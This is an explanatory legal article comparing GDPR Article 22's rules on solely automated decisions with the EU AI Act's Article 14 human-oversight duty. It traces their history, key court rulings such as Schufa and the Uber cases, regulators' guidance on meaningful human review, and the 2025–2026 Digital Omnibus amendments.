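# Human intervention and override requirements in the GDPR and the EU AI Act

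## What are the two provisions, and where did they come from?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) are European Union laws, and each has a provision meant to keep people in charge when machines help to judge other people. The GDPR governs the use of personal data. Its Article 22 restricts decisions made about a person without meaningful human involvement, and it lets that person ask for a human to review the case. The AI Act governs AI systems from design to use. Its Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to build them so that a person can monitor, overrule and stop them.

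The GDPR puts its duties mainly on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. It protects the data subject, the person the data is about. When a bank scores a loan application, the bank is the controller and the applicant is the data subject.

The AI Act instead defines roles by position in the supply chain. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) maps the six main ones, of which the provider and the deployer matter most for human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online edition of that part of the Act, defines the provider as the organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. A bank that buys and uses a scoring tool is a deployer, and a bank that builds one for its own use is both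 provider and deployer. Someone who uses a chatbot for private purposes is not a deployer. The Act also covers providers outside the EU if they place AI systems on the EU market, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

The Act protects anyone whose health, safety or fundamental rights an AI system may endanger, even if the system does not handle their data. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk AI systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, through which the Act covers AI in products such as medical devices.

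The GDPR's *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* gives data subjects the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists three exceptions in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*: the person has expressly consented, the decision is necessary for a contract, or EU or national law authorises it. According to the text in Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, a controller that relies on consent or contract must still offer human intervention, meaning review by a person, and let the data subject give their view and contest the outcome.

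Article 14 obliges providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The current text, given in full in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that these overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. Article 14 sets a condition that a product must meet and gives the rejected applicant nothing directly, whereas Article 22 creates a right that an individual can invoke.

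### Article 22: from Paris in 1978 to the GDPR

The first of these ideas dates back to a French data protection law, Law 78-17 of 6 January 1978, whose final text the Senate adopted on 21 December 1977. That text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), opens with the principle that computing must serve every citizen. Article 2 bars courts from basing a decision that assesses human conduct on automated processing that defines the person's profile or personality. The rule for administrative and private decisions is weaker, and lets an official or employer use such processing as long as it is not the only basis for the decision. Article 3 adds a right to know and dispute the information and reasoning behind automated results.

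European law adopted only the weaker rule. Bygrave (2000) traces how this happened in *Minding the machine*. Few countries had copied the French provisions by the early 1990s, though Portugal did so in 1991 and Spain in 1992. The European Commission's first draft of a data protection directive, in 1990, stayed close to the French wording, with its references to "sole basis" and "profile or personality". A second draft in 1992 covered only decisions that adversely affected the person. The final version, Article 15 of Directive 95/46/EC, dropped the word "adversely" and gave people the right not to be subject to decisions with legal or significant effects that were based solely on automated evaluation of matters such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work.

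The Commission gave two reasons for the rule, which are in tension. In 1990 it feared that people would lose all influence over institutions that judged them by their "data shadow", the image of a person formed from records. In 1992 it added that a computer's result has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. Bygrave read a third concern into these passages, the threat to human dignity, and argued that "being judged by a machine" might in some circumstances be a significant effect in itself.

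The 1990 fear was that decisions would be made without any human involvement, and a rule against solely automated decisions addresses that fairly well. The rule is poorly suited to the Commission's 1992 fear that a person would be involved but defer to the computer. An organisation can avoid the rule by adding a person to the process, and that person may then defer in exactly this way. Bygrave therefore argued for reading "solely" less strictly. On his reading, a decision issued in an official's name still counts as solely automated if nobody actively assessed the computer's result before it became final. Lawyers now use the term "token involvement" for a human step that exists on paper but does not affect the outcome.

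The right to human intervention also goes back to the 1992 draft. The Commission's commentary, which Bygrave quotes, allowed a bank to grant loans on a score alone. If the score was negative, the bank had to safeguard the applicant's interests, for example by delaying its answer until it had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. The 1995 directive was vaguer, and its only example of a safeguard was an arrangement that let people put their point of view. Bygrave considered the protection as a whole weak. On his reading, a controller faced with an objection had to review its criteria critically but did not have to change them, and so many conditions had to hold at once that the right resembled "a house of cards". National laws also differed, with Norway giving people a right they could choose to exercise and Belgium prohibiting the decisions outright.

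The GDPR replaced the directive and has applied since 25 May 2018. It made human intervention an express minimum safeguard for decisions based on contract or consent, and dropped the requirement that the processing evaluate someone's personal aspects. It also added the consent exception, which the Commission had rejected in 1992, reasoning that job-seekers and employers are not on equal terms.

### Article 14: from ethics guidelines to the AI Act

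Article 14 has a shorter history, which began outside data protection law. In June 2018 the Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence to write ethics guidelines and policy recommendations (Smuha, 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). The group published a draft that December, consulted on it and delivered a revised version in March 2019 (European Commission, 2019, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*). The final guidelines came out on 8 April 2019 (Ó Fathaigh, 2019, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*).

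The guidelines were not binding. They set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI, the first of which was "human agency and oversight". ERA Portal Austria's *AI Ethics Guidelines* lists the group's three approaches to achieving it. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes, which the group thought impossible or undesirable in many cases. With a human on the loop, people take part in the design and then monitor the system at work. With a human in command, a person oversees the system's activity as a whole and decides whether and when to use it.

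The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 and gave its reasons in the *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021). The proposal turned oversight from an ethical recommendation into a legal requirement for high-risk systems. Article 14 lists what the overseer must be able to do instead of using the three labels, and the form of oversight depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Negotiators also lowered one demand on overseers, who were expected to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations in the 2021 draft but only to "properly understand" the relevant ones in the final text. Parliament and Council adopted the Act on 13 June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024.

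The wording of the two provisions reflects their origins. Article 22 of the GDPR grew out of a concern for dignity and participation. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is part of a set of product safety rules and shares their vocabulary, including intended purpose, foreseeable misuse and a "safe state" in which a machine can stop.

### Deciding and supervising

"Human involvement" covers two quite different jobs. One is approving a decision before it takes effect, as when a caseworker must sign before the office refuses a benefit. The other is monitoring a system that acts by itself, as when an employee watches a system that blocks suspicious card payments. He may step in if something looks wrong, but the block stands if he does nothing.

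Article 22 of the GDPR concerns human involvement in individual decisions. Whether it applies depends on whether a person took a real part in reaching the decision. Where the law permits a solely automated decision, Article 22 entitles the data subject to human review on request. Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly concerns human oversight of the system in use. It requires that somebody be able to monitor and interrupt the system, but it generally does not require anyone to approve each output before it takes effect.

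The one exception is remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by matching faces on camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. These people are making the decision, since the deployer cannot act if they do not respond. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

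The same person can be both decision-maker and overseer. A recruiter may use a ranked list of candidates to decide whom to invite, and her employer may also have assigned her to oversee the ranking system. Automation bias can cause mistakes in either role. In the text that the European Commission publishes, the Act defines this bias as a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a high-risk system's output, particularly when the system gives people information or recommendations for their own decisions. The recruiter may accept the ranking without examining it when she decides whom to invite, or assume there is a good reason for a strange result when she oversees the system.

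The Commission described much the same tendency in 1992, without calling it automation bias. Article 22 of the GDPR does not mention it. Article 14 of the AI Act does, but its requirement is modest. The provider must supply the system in a way that lets overseers "remain aware" of the tendency, and a person can be aware of a bias and still have it.

### What applies now

Only the GDPR provision is in operation. The AI Act's high-risk duties, including Article 14, were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. The AI Act dates in the table come from that law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

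| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, general date of application | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 14, for uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14, for products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, high-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The Commission had proposed the delay on 19 November 2025. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, explains that member states were late in designating the authorities that would enforce the Act, and that the technical standards providers need in order to comply were also late. Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Act's general date of application did not change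 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026), so other parts of the Act now apply but the oversight duty does not yet apply.

Some systems may never have to comply with Article 14. The high-risk rules do not cover a system already on the market when they start to apply, unless its design later changes significantly. Under the new law's recitals, if a provider has sold even one unit by then, it may keep selling units of the same type and model without additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay in use at private firms for years without having to satisfy Article 14. Only systems intended for public authorities face a final deadline, shown in the last row of the table.

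The amending law loosened two other rules relevant to human oversight. For AI in products covered by their own safety laws, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where providers may depart from particular requirements, potentially including Article 14, because the product law protects people at least as well. The law also relaxed the general duty on staff training. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy", the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. They must now take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

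The AI Act does not change Article 22 of the GDPR, which protects people against solely automated decisions. A bank that refuses a loan by algorithm must respect that protection now and will have to deal with Article 14 of the AI Act later.

Both laws give someone the power to overrule a machine. The caseworker may refuse to sign, and the overseer may press the stop button. To use that power well, they need to notice when an output is wrong, which takes time, information and some knowledge of how the system fails. They also need an employer who will accept the delay when they object. The wording of the two articles leaves open whether people with the legal power to intervene will be able to use it.

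## What does Article 22 give a person facing an automated decision?

The four paragraphs of Article 22 set out the rule against solely automated decisions, the exceptions to it, the safeguards a controller owes the data subject, and a limit on the use of sensitive data. A person's protection depends heavily on which exception the controller relies on, and under one of them the article itself does not guarantee human review.

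### The rule and its reach

Article 22(1) covers a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects for the data subject or "similarly significantly affects" them. Such decisions often use profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics, but do not require it. For example, a speeding fine that a computer issues from camera evidence alone involves no profiling. The Court of Justice of the European Union has interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include some credit scores. Whether a decision is "solely" automated depends on whether a person took a meaningful part in it.

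A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or status. Examples in the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines on automated decision-making include cancelling a contract, denying housing benefit and refusing someone entry at a border. The European Data Protection Board replaced the Working Party, a body of national regulators, in 2018.

A "similarly significant" effect is less clearly defined than a legal one. Recital 71, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement. The Working Party suggested asking whether the decision seriously affects someone's circumstances or choices, whether the effect lasts, and whether it leads to exclusion or discrimination. In its view, most targeted advertising falls below this threshold, but repeatedly showing high-interest loans to someone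 the advertiser knows is in debt might cross it.

### The exceptions

The contract exception applies when the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the data subject. On the Working Party's reading of "necessary", a controller cannot use this exception if an effective and less intrusive method would achieve the same goal. Its example of necessity is an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and cannot draw up a shortlist without first sifting them by machine.

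Explicit consent requires an express statement of agreement, and under the GDPR's general rules the person must be free to refuse and to withdraw consent later. That freedom is hard to provide if refusing an automated decision means going without the loan or the job. A controller that wants to rely on consent therefore usually needs to offer a human decision to those who decline.

The remaining exception covers decisions that EU or national law authorises. Recital 71 mentions the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority issue a fully automated decision if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves no discretion. French law, from which Article 22 derives, now allows public bodies to take individual decisions by algorithm alone if they use no sensitive data and can explain in detail how the processing works. The Constitutional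 Council upheld this in 2018, noting that an official who hears an appeal may not rely on the algorithm alone. It also ruled out algorithms that revise their own rules without the authority's control.

Paragraph 4 narrows all the exceptions. A solely automated decision may not use special categories of data, which include health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless the person has explicitly consented to that use or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. The controller must also have suitable safeguards. A life insurer that sets premiums automatically from medical records therefore cannot rely on contractual necessity alone. In 2022 the Court of Justice held, in a Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests, that data that can reveal a sensitive fact indirectly also count as sensitive. For example, a spouse's name can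 reveal sexual orientation. The limit could therefore also apply to a model trained on shopping habits or addresses, even if it uses no field called "religion" or "health".

### Prohibition or right?

Under Article 22(1), the data subject "shall have the right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision. For years lawyers disagreed about whether this forbids the decision or only lets the person object to it. National laws had already differed on this under the 1995 directive.

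Whether Article 22(1) gives a right to object or imposes a prohibition matters most to people who never complain. If it only gives a right to object, a bank may refuse every loan application automatically until an applicant objects, and applicants who do not know that a machine decided will not object. If it is a prohibition, the bank needs an exception before it uses the system, and a regulator can act without waiting for a complaint.

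The wording favours the narrower reading, that Article 22 gives a right to object. The article sits in the GDPR's chapter on data subjects' rights, under a heading that begins "Right to object". Elsewhere, the legislators wrote bans explicitly. Article 9 says that the processing of sensitive data "shall be prohibited", and the provision on automated decisions in the directive on police data, which they adopted on the same day, also uses the word "prohibited". In 2021, the legal scholar Luca Tosoni used arguments of this kind to build a detailed case for the right to object.

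The structure of Article 22, however, suggests that it prohibits these decisions unless an exception applies. Paragraph 3 gives safeguards to people whose cases fall under the contract and consent exceptions. It gives none to people whose cases fall under no exception, which makes sense if those decisions are unlawful anyway. If they were lawful until someone objected, a person who had never agreed to anything would start with less protection than a person who had consented. Recital 71 also says that such decisions "should be allowed" in the excepted cases, which implies that they are otherwise forbidden. The Working Party took this view in its guidelines.

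On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21, which concerned Schufa, Germany's largest credit bureau. It held that Article 22(1) prohibits exclusively automated decisions in principle, and that a breach can occur even if nobody individually invokes the article. The controller must therefore be able to show which exception applies. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the current law as a general ban on exclusively automated decisions with a list of permitted cases.

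### What a human intervention must achieve

When a decision relies on the contract or consent exception, paragraph 3 entitles the person at least to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. For example, if a lender's system rejects someone because of a debt she paid off last year, she can demand that an employee look at the case, tell the employee about the payment, and argue that the refusal should be overturned.

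The GDPR does not define human intervention. According to the Working Party, the reviewer must have the authority and capability to change the decision, and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the data subject has added. A call-centre employee who can only read the result off a screen would not meet that standard, and a reviewer who just reruns the same model on the same data would not either, because no person would have reconsidered the decision.

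The controller must normally tell the person what it has done within one month of the request, and it must generally act free of charge. It may take up to two more months if the request is complex or there are many requests. A month can be too long for someone whose tenancy or job offer depends on the answer.

The reviewer need not reach a different result, much as Bygrave found under the 1995 directive. The GDPR adds an express right to contest the decision but gives little detail about the process. Paragraph 3 does not require a hearing or a reviewer who is independent of the original decision. American law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued in 2021 that the regulation creates a right to contest AI decisions but leaves its content largely open. A person who is still dissatisfied can complain to a data protection authority or go to court, though both usually take much longer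 than the original decision did.

If the controller relies on a law instead, paragraph 3 does not apply, and that law must contain its own suitable safeguards. Article 22 does not list them, but in Schufa the Court read the exception with recital 71 and said that they include at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to challenge the decision. The text of Article 22 alone would have let a parliament choose a different form of protection, such as an ordinary appeal. A person may still find the right easier to use against a bank than against a tax office, because she can rely on the GDPR itself against the bank, while against the tax office she has to look for the right in national legislation and perhaps argue that the legislation falls short.

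Human intervention under paragraph 3 also comes after the decision has taken effect, and only if the data subject asks for it. People who do not ask, because they are unaware of the right or assume that a refusal was sound, get no review.

### Why contesting needs information

An applicant who is told only that she was refused has little to say to a reviewer, because she does not know whether the system used an old address, confused her with someone else or gave weight to something true about her. The GDPR addresses this lack of information outside Article 22. Controllers must tell people in advance about solely automated decisions, and Article 15 lets anyone subject to one request "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decision's significance and likely consequences.

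How much this requires was unclear until the Court of Justice decided case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by the bureau Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the bureau to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment, and the courts agreed that it had told her too little. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, refused to act because it considered that the bureau had already provided enough. The customer challenged that refusal, and the Viennese court asked the Court of Justice what the bureau had to tell her.

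The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the bureau had actually applied to her data to reach the result. It tied this right directly to Article 22, because people who do not understand why a decision went against them cannot properly use their rights to express a view and to contest it. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a controller does not meet its duty by handing over the algorithm, a complex formula or an account of every processing step. It may be enough to tell the person how far a change in particular data would have changed the result. Most applicants would find it more useful to learn that they would have passed with no missed payment in 2023 than to receive a list of model weights.

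Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy, and Austrian law excluded access as a rule when it would endanger a business secret. The Court rejected such blanket exclusions. A controller that believes the explanation would reveal a secret, or other people's data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much to disclose.

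The judgment sets a demanding standard for what the explanation must contain, but a full explanation can still be hard to get. Credit decisions often involve two organisations, one that calculates the score and one that acts on it. The bureau can explain how it reached the score, but only the phone company can say what threshold it applied and whether other factors affected the decision. A customer may therefore have to ask both, and each has a month or more to answer. This right is separate from the AI Act's right to an explanation.

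In 2023 Berlin's data protection commissioner fined a bank €300,000 for failing to explain why it had automatically rejected a customer's credit card application. The customer had a regular high income and a good credit record. When he asked for the reasons, the bank gave him only general information about its scoring procedure, so he could not contest the refusal effectively.

In September 2025, Hamburg's commissioner announced a fine of €492,000 against a financial company on similar facts. The company's system had rejected several credit card applications from customers with good credit records, and the company had not adequately answered those who asked why. In both cases the fine was for failing to explain the decision, and the automation itself could have been lawful. For a company that processes thousands of applications a day, recording the main reasons at the moment of decision may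 be cheaper than reconstructing them for each customer who complains.

### The proposed rewrite

The European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 in November 2025, in the data protection part of its Digital Omnibus package. This is still a proposal, separate from the amending law that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties.

A February 2026 document of the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate legislation, reproduces the Commission's version. That version no longer words the rule as a right. A significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where the contract, legal or consent exception applies. For the contract exception, the Commission added that the necessity requirement could be met "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". The accompanying recital explained that the controller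 may automate a decision even if a human could also take it. If several automated solutions are equally effective, the controller should choose the less intrusive one.

EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights organisations, objected that the provision would shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, and AK Europa likewise saw a departure from the general ban. This criticism is partly about emphasis, because a rule that permits something "only where" certain conditions hold still forbids it in all other cases, without requiring anyone to object. In that respect, the Commission's sentence is arguably closer to the Schufa judgment than the present text is.

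The added phrase on necessity would change more. At present, a bank has difficulty showing that automation is necessary if a loan officer could make the decision at reasonable cost. With the phrase, having a loan officer available would no longer count against the bank. A lender always has to decide whether to lend, so the contract exception could come to cover most automated lending and much automated recruitment. Applicants would keep the right to human intervention but would depend on it far more, because the necessity requirement would rule out fewer systems beforehand.

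The EU's data protection regulators adopted a joint opinion on the whole proposal in February, and the Council's first draft followed later that month. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the draft appeared to drop the proposed changes to the structure of Article 22, along with a contested new definition of personal data. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi welcomed the removal of what it called a proposal to weaken the article.

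An amendment to Article 22 returned in a different form in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft dated 21 May. The draft restores the statement that the data subject has the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision. It merges the rule and the exceptions into one paragraph and restates the safeguards, including human intervention, followed by the limit on sensitive data. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that the Cypriot presidency, which then chaired the Council's negotiations, presented the draft to member states on 27 May.

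Restoring the old wording should preserve the prohibition, since the Court of Justice based its ruling on those words. But the exception for decisions necessary for a contract could still become looser, even if the final article omits the Commission's phrase. The revised recital appears to keep the Commission's central point, that a controller may automate a decision that a human could also have taken. A recital cannot override an article, but courts use recitals to interpret articles, and "necessary" is open enough for this recital to influence its meaning.

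The presidency did not present the change to Article 22 as a relaxation. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note of 11 June, lists the ways the compromise simplifies the GDPR, such as for breach notifications and cookie banners, but does not include automated decisions. The note records no change to the article or its recital since the previous draft. It also reports that many governments regretted the lack of an impact assessment for the proposal, so legislators have no official estimate of how many more decisions companies would automate under a looser test.

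Another part of the package could affect people who want to contest a decision. The Commission wanted controllers to be able to refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the data subject "abuses" the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Someone who requests an explanation from a credit bureau mainly wants the loan, and the bureau could argue that this is such a purpose, although the Court has treated access to the explanation as the precondition for contesting the decision. The Council's drafts instead require the controller to demonstrate an abusive intention. The recital in the May draft gives examples such as a request made only to provoke a refusal and then claim compensation, which is very different from an applicant asking why she was turned down. The drafts also relieve some controllers of the duty to inform people when collecting their data, but they protect applicants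 like her by keeping that duty for controllers that take automated decisions under Article 22.

On 22 June, the presidency sent the member states' ambassadors a draft negotiating mandate, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which again includes the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision. Governments agreed a position only on 21 October, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), so the wording that the Council defends may differ from the June draft. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* identifies document ST 14756/26 as the agreed mandate. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

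Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the two institutions can negotiate a final text only after that. Until a new law applies, a controller that wants to automate a contract decision must still show that automation is necessary under the existing Article 22, and an applicant it refuses can still demand that a person review the decision.

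## How much human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22?

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a controller can avoid it by giving a person a real part in the decision. A bank whose software refuses loans without human involvement must rely on an exception and give applicants safeguards. If a loan officer decides each case with the software's help, Article 22 requires neither, although the rest of the GDPR still applies. An organisation that handles thousands of applications a month therefore has a reason to add a human reviewer at the end of the process, but also a commercial incentive to make the review quick.

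Bygrave saw this danger in the 1995 directive, and regulators have since adopted much of his reading of "solely". In the harder cases, employees do more than pass on the computer's result. Some judges have decided these cases by looking at what the employees did, and others by looking at how closely the final outcome followed the computer's result.

### The regulators' test

The Article 29 Working Party set out the basic test in its guidelines (WP251), adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018. The Working Party wrote that a controller cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement" and that oversight of a decision must be more than "a token gesture". The oversight must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, which is much the same standard that the Working Party set for a later review under Article 22(3).

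A decision is still solely automated if, for example, an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without actually influencing the result. Article 22 does not apply if a system produces what amounts to a recommendation and a person reviews it and weighs other factors before deciding. The Working Party also told controllers to record how far people take part in the decision, and at what stage, as part of their data protection impact assessment, the risk analysis that the GDPR requires before high-risk processing.

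A reviewer needs both the authority and the competence to change a decision. A branch employee who understands a credit file very well but has no permission to depart from the score would not qualify, and neither would her manager if he has that permission but has never learned what the score measures. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), applies the same guidelines and adds that many decisions people think of as automated do involve somebody. That person must take an active part for the decision to fall outside Article 22.

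The Dutch data protection authority goes into more detail in a draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), which it put out for consultation in March 2025. It published the final guidance on 23 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The regulator uses "human intervention" more broadly than Article 22(3) does. It mainly means a person's involvement before a decision takes effect, which keeps the decision outside Article 22, but it considers most of its advice relevant to later reviews too.

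The draft starts with the information a reviewer may consider. A reviewer who can consider only the data that the algorithm used may add so little that the decision still counts as solely automated. In one of the draft's examples, an algorithm marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer because he clocked in late, although the calendar shows that he had a dentist's appointment. In another, a misplaced comma makes an ordinary amount look like a sign of fraud. To catch such errors, the reviewer needs access to information that the system lacked and a way to correct the data or contact the person concerned. The regulator also warns that more questions can burden that person, so the reviewer's freedom to investigate has limits.

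Formal authority to override a system may mean little in practice. In an example from the draft, a manager sees that a monitoring system has linked a warning to the wrong employee, but nobody has shown her how to change the record. The draft also cites research on Poland's public employment service, where staff rarely corrected job-seekers' profiles. A handbook told them that the system logged every change, and a trainer had warned them that the ministry would check and that they would have to explain themselves. The rules let them override the system, so on paper they satisfied the first half of the Working Party's test.

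The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens sets no minimum review time per case, because the right amount depends on the decision, but it treats daily targets as a warning sign. A person who only checks a finished output does so when the decision has "essentially already been made", though a thorough analysis at that point can still be meaningful. Presentation also influences the reviewer. A risk score in red suggests guilt, and a reviewer who reads "potential fraudster" first will tend to judge the rest of the file by it.

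The draft also proposes ways to test whether review works. An organisation can count how often reviewers reject the algorithm's output, give them deliberately false results to see if they notice, or have them decide some cases before they see the output. Experiments on human reviewers give good reason for such checks.

None of this binds a court, and the regulator says its document is not a checklist. According to the press release, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the final guidance also does not address when the outcome of a process is a "decision" or when a decision affects somebody significantly. The first question was the central issue in the leading case.

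### When a score is already the decision

Schufa supplies lenders with scores that predict whether a person will repay. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), a lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information from Schufa. She asked Schufa what data it held about her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. Schufa told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said it only informed its business customers, who took the actual decisions.

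In June 2020, Hesse's data protection commissioner refused to order Schufa to do more. OQ challenged the refusal in the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

Schufa's argument would have left OQ unable to get information about the logic of her score from anyone. The Wiesbaden court pointed out that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, Schufa would not have to give her this information, since it had decided nothing. The lender did not have the information, so it could not give it to her either.

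The Court of Justice agreed that this was a gap. Nobody disputed that Schufa produced its scores automatically (Verfassungsblog, 2023), so the question was whether the score or the later refusal was the decision. The Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that an insufficient score led "in almost all cases" to a refusal. In a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, it warned that treating the score as merely preparatory would risk circumventing Article 22. It therefore held that a credit bureau takes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which a third party "draws strongly" in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

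The Working Party asked what the reviewer could do and actually did, but the Court did not examine the work of anyone at the lender. On the Court's reasoning, Article 22 can apply to the score even if a loan officer has full authority to approve OQ's application, because in practice loan officers nearly always follow the score. A controller therefore cannot avoid Article 22 merely because one company runs the automated processing and another employs the reviewer.

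The ruling also creates a difficulty for the bureau, because whether its score is a decision depends on how its customers use it, which the bureau may not know. One lender may refuse everybody below a threshold, while another treats the score as one factor among ten. The bureau would then need an exception for its dealings with the first lender and perhaps not with the second.

The Court did not decide whether Schufa's scoring was lawful. According to the law firm Michalsons, the Court sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law contained a valid exemption. That court had already expressed serious doubts, because the German provision regulated the use of scores and not their calculation.

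### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined human reviewers much more closely than the court in Schufa did eight months later. On 4 April 2023 it ruled in three cases that drivers had brought against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. The drivers wanted to know how the companies' systems had treated them. Their right under Article 15 to information about the logic of a decision depended largely on whether the decision fell under Article 22.

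One case concerned drivers in the United Kingdom and Portugal whose accounts Uber had deactivated over alleged fraud. Uber replied that its software only flagged suspected fraud. It said employees of a specialist risk team in Kraków then investigated, and two of them had to agree before Uber closed an account permanently. The Amsterdam District Court had accepted this explanation in March 2021 and found that the decisions were not solely automated.

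The Court of Appeal took the opposite view. Uber had described a procedure but had not shown the employees' qualifications or level of knowledge, and the drivers had had no real opportunity to put their side to the people judging them. The court concluded that the human contribution was little more than a purely symbolic act. Uber therefore had to explain the decisions to the drivers.

Uber's formal procedure was fairly demanding because it required two reviewers to agree. It failed to take the decisions outside Article 22 because Uber could not prove that the reviewers contributed anything of substance. A second reviewer adds little if both only glance at the same fraud alert, and neither can discover an innocent explanation that only the driver knows.

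The judgments against Uber and Ola also dealt with systems that allocate trips, set fares and rate drivers, and with Ola's fraud scores and earnings profiles. Much of the argument was about whether the effects were serious enough for Article 22 to apply. The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, summarised the result in its advice to the government, *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). Some decisions affected how much work drivers received, and so their income. Others involved accusations that could lead to a report to the licensing authority or the loss of a taxi licence. It also mattered that the decisions kept recurring, each with a financial effect, because losing one trip costs a driver little but decisions on every trip can determine what he earns.

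### Austria's scores for job-seekers

The Austrian litigation raised the same issue in the public employment service, the AMS, where the law assigned the decision to a counsellor. The AMS developed a model that estimated each job-seeker's chance of finding work from data such as age, sex, education, health and employment history, and sorted people into groups with high, medium and low prospects. A counsellor would take the group into account when choosing what support to offer, such as a training course. The service intended to concentrate its more expensive help on the middle group.

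In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned the AMS's use of the system from the start of 2021, finding that it lacked an adequate legal basis. The AMS appealed, arguing that the counsellors made the final decisions and had been instructed that they did. The Federal Administrative Court accepted this argument in December 2020 and overturned the ban.

The Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside on 21 December 2023, two weeks after Schufa. Following the Court of Justice, it considered that calculating a job-seeker's chances could itself be an automated decision if the counsellors' later choices depended heavily on the result. The counsellors' formal right to decide was not enough to settle whether they did, so the court sent the case back to the lower court to establish what role the result really played.

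This is harder to establish than it was for Schufa, because the AMS had so far only tested its system. The Wiesbaden court could point to what happened to people with low scores. A court assessing a new system has to predict how counsellors will behave, mostly from their employer's instructions and training. These have some weight, since the Dutch regulator's draft guidance cites the Austrian case for the rule that a controller must train and instruct reviewers so that they do not adopt an algorithm's results uncritically. But the Polish example suggests that training can also lead staff to leave the results unchanged.

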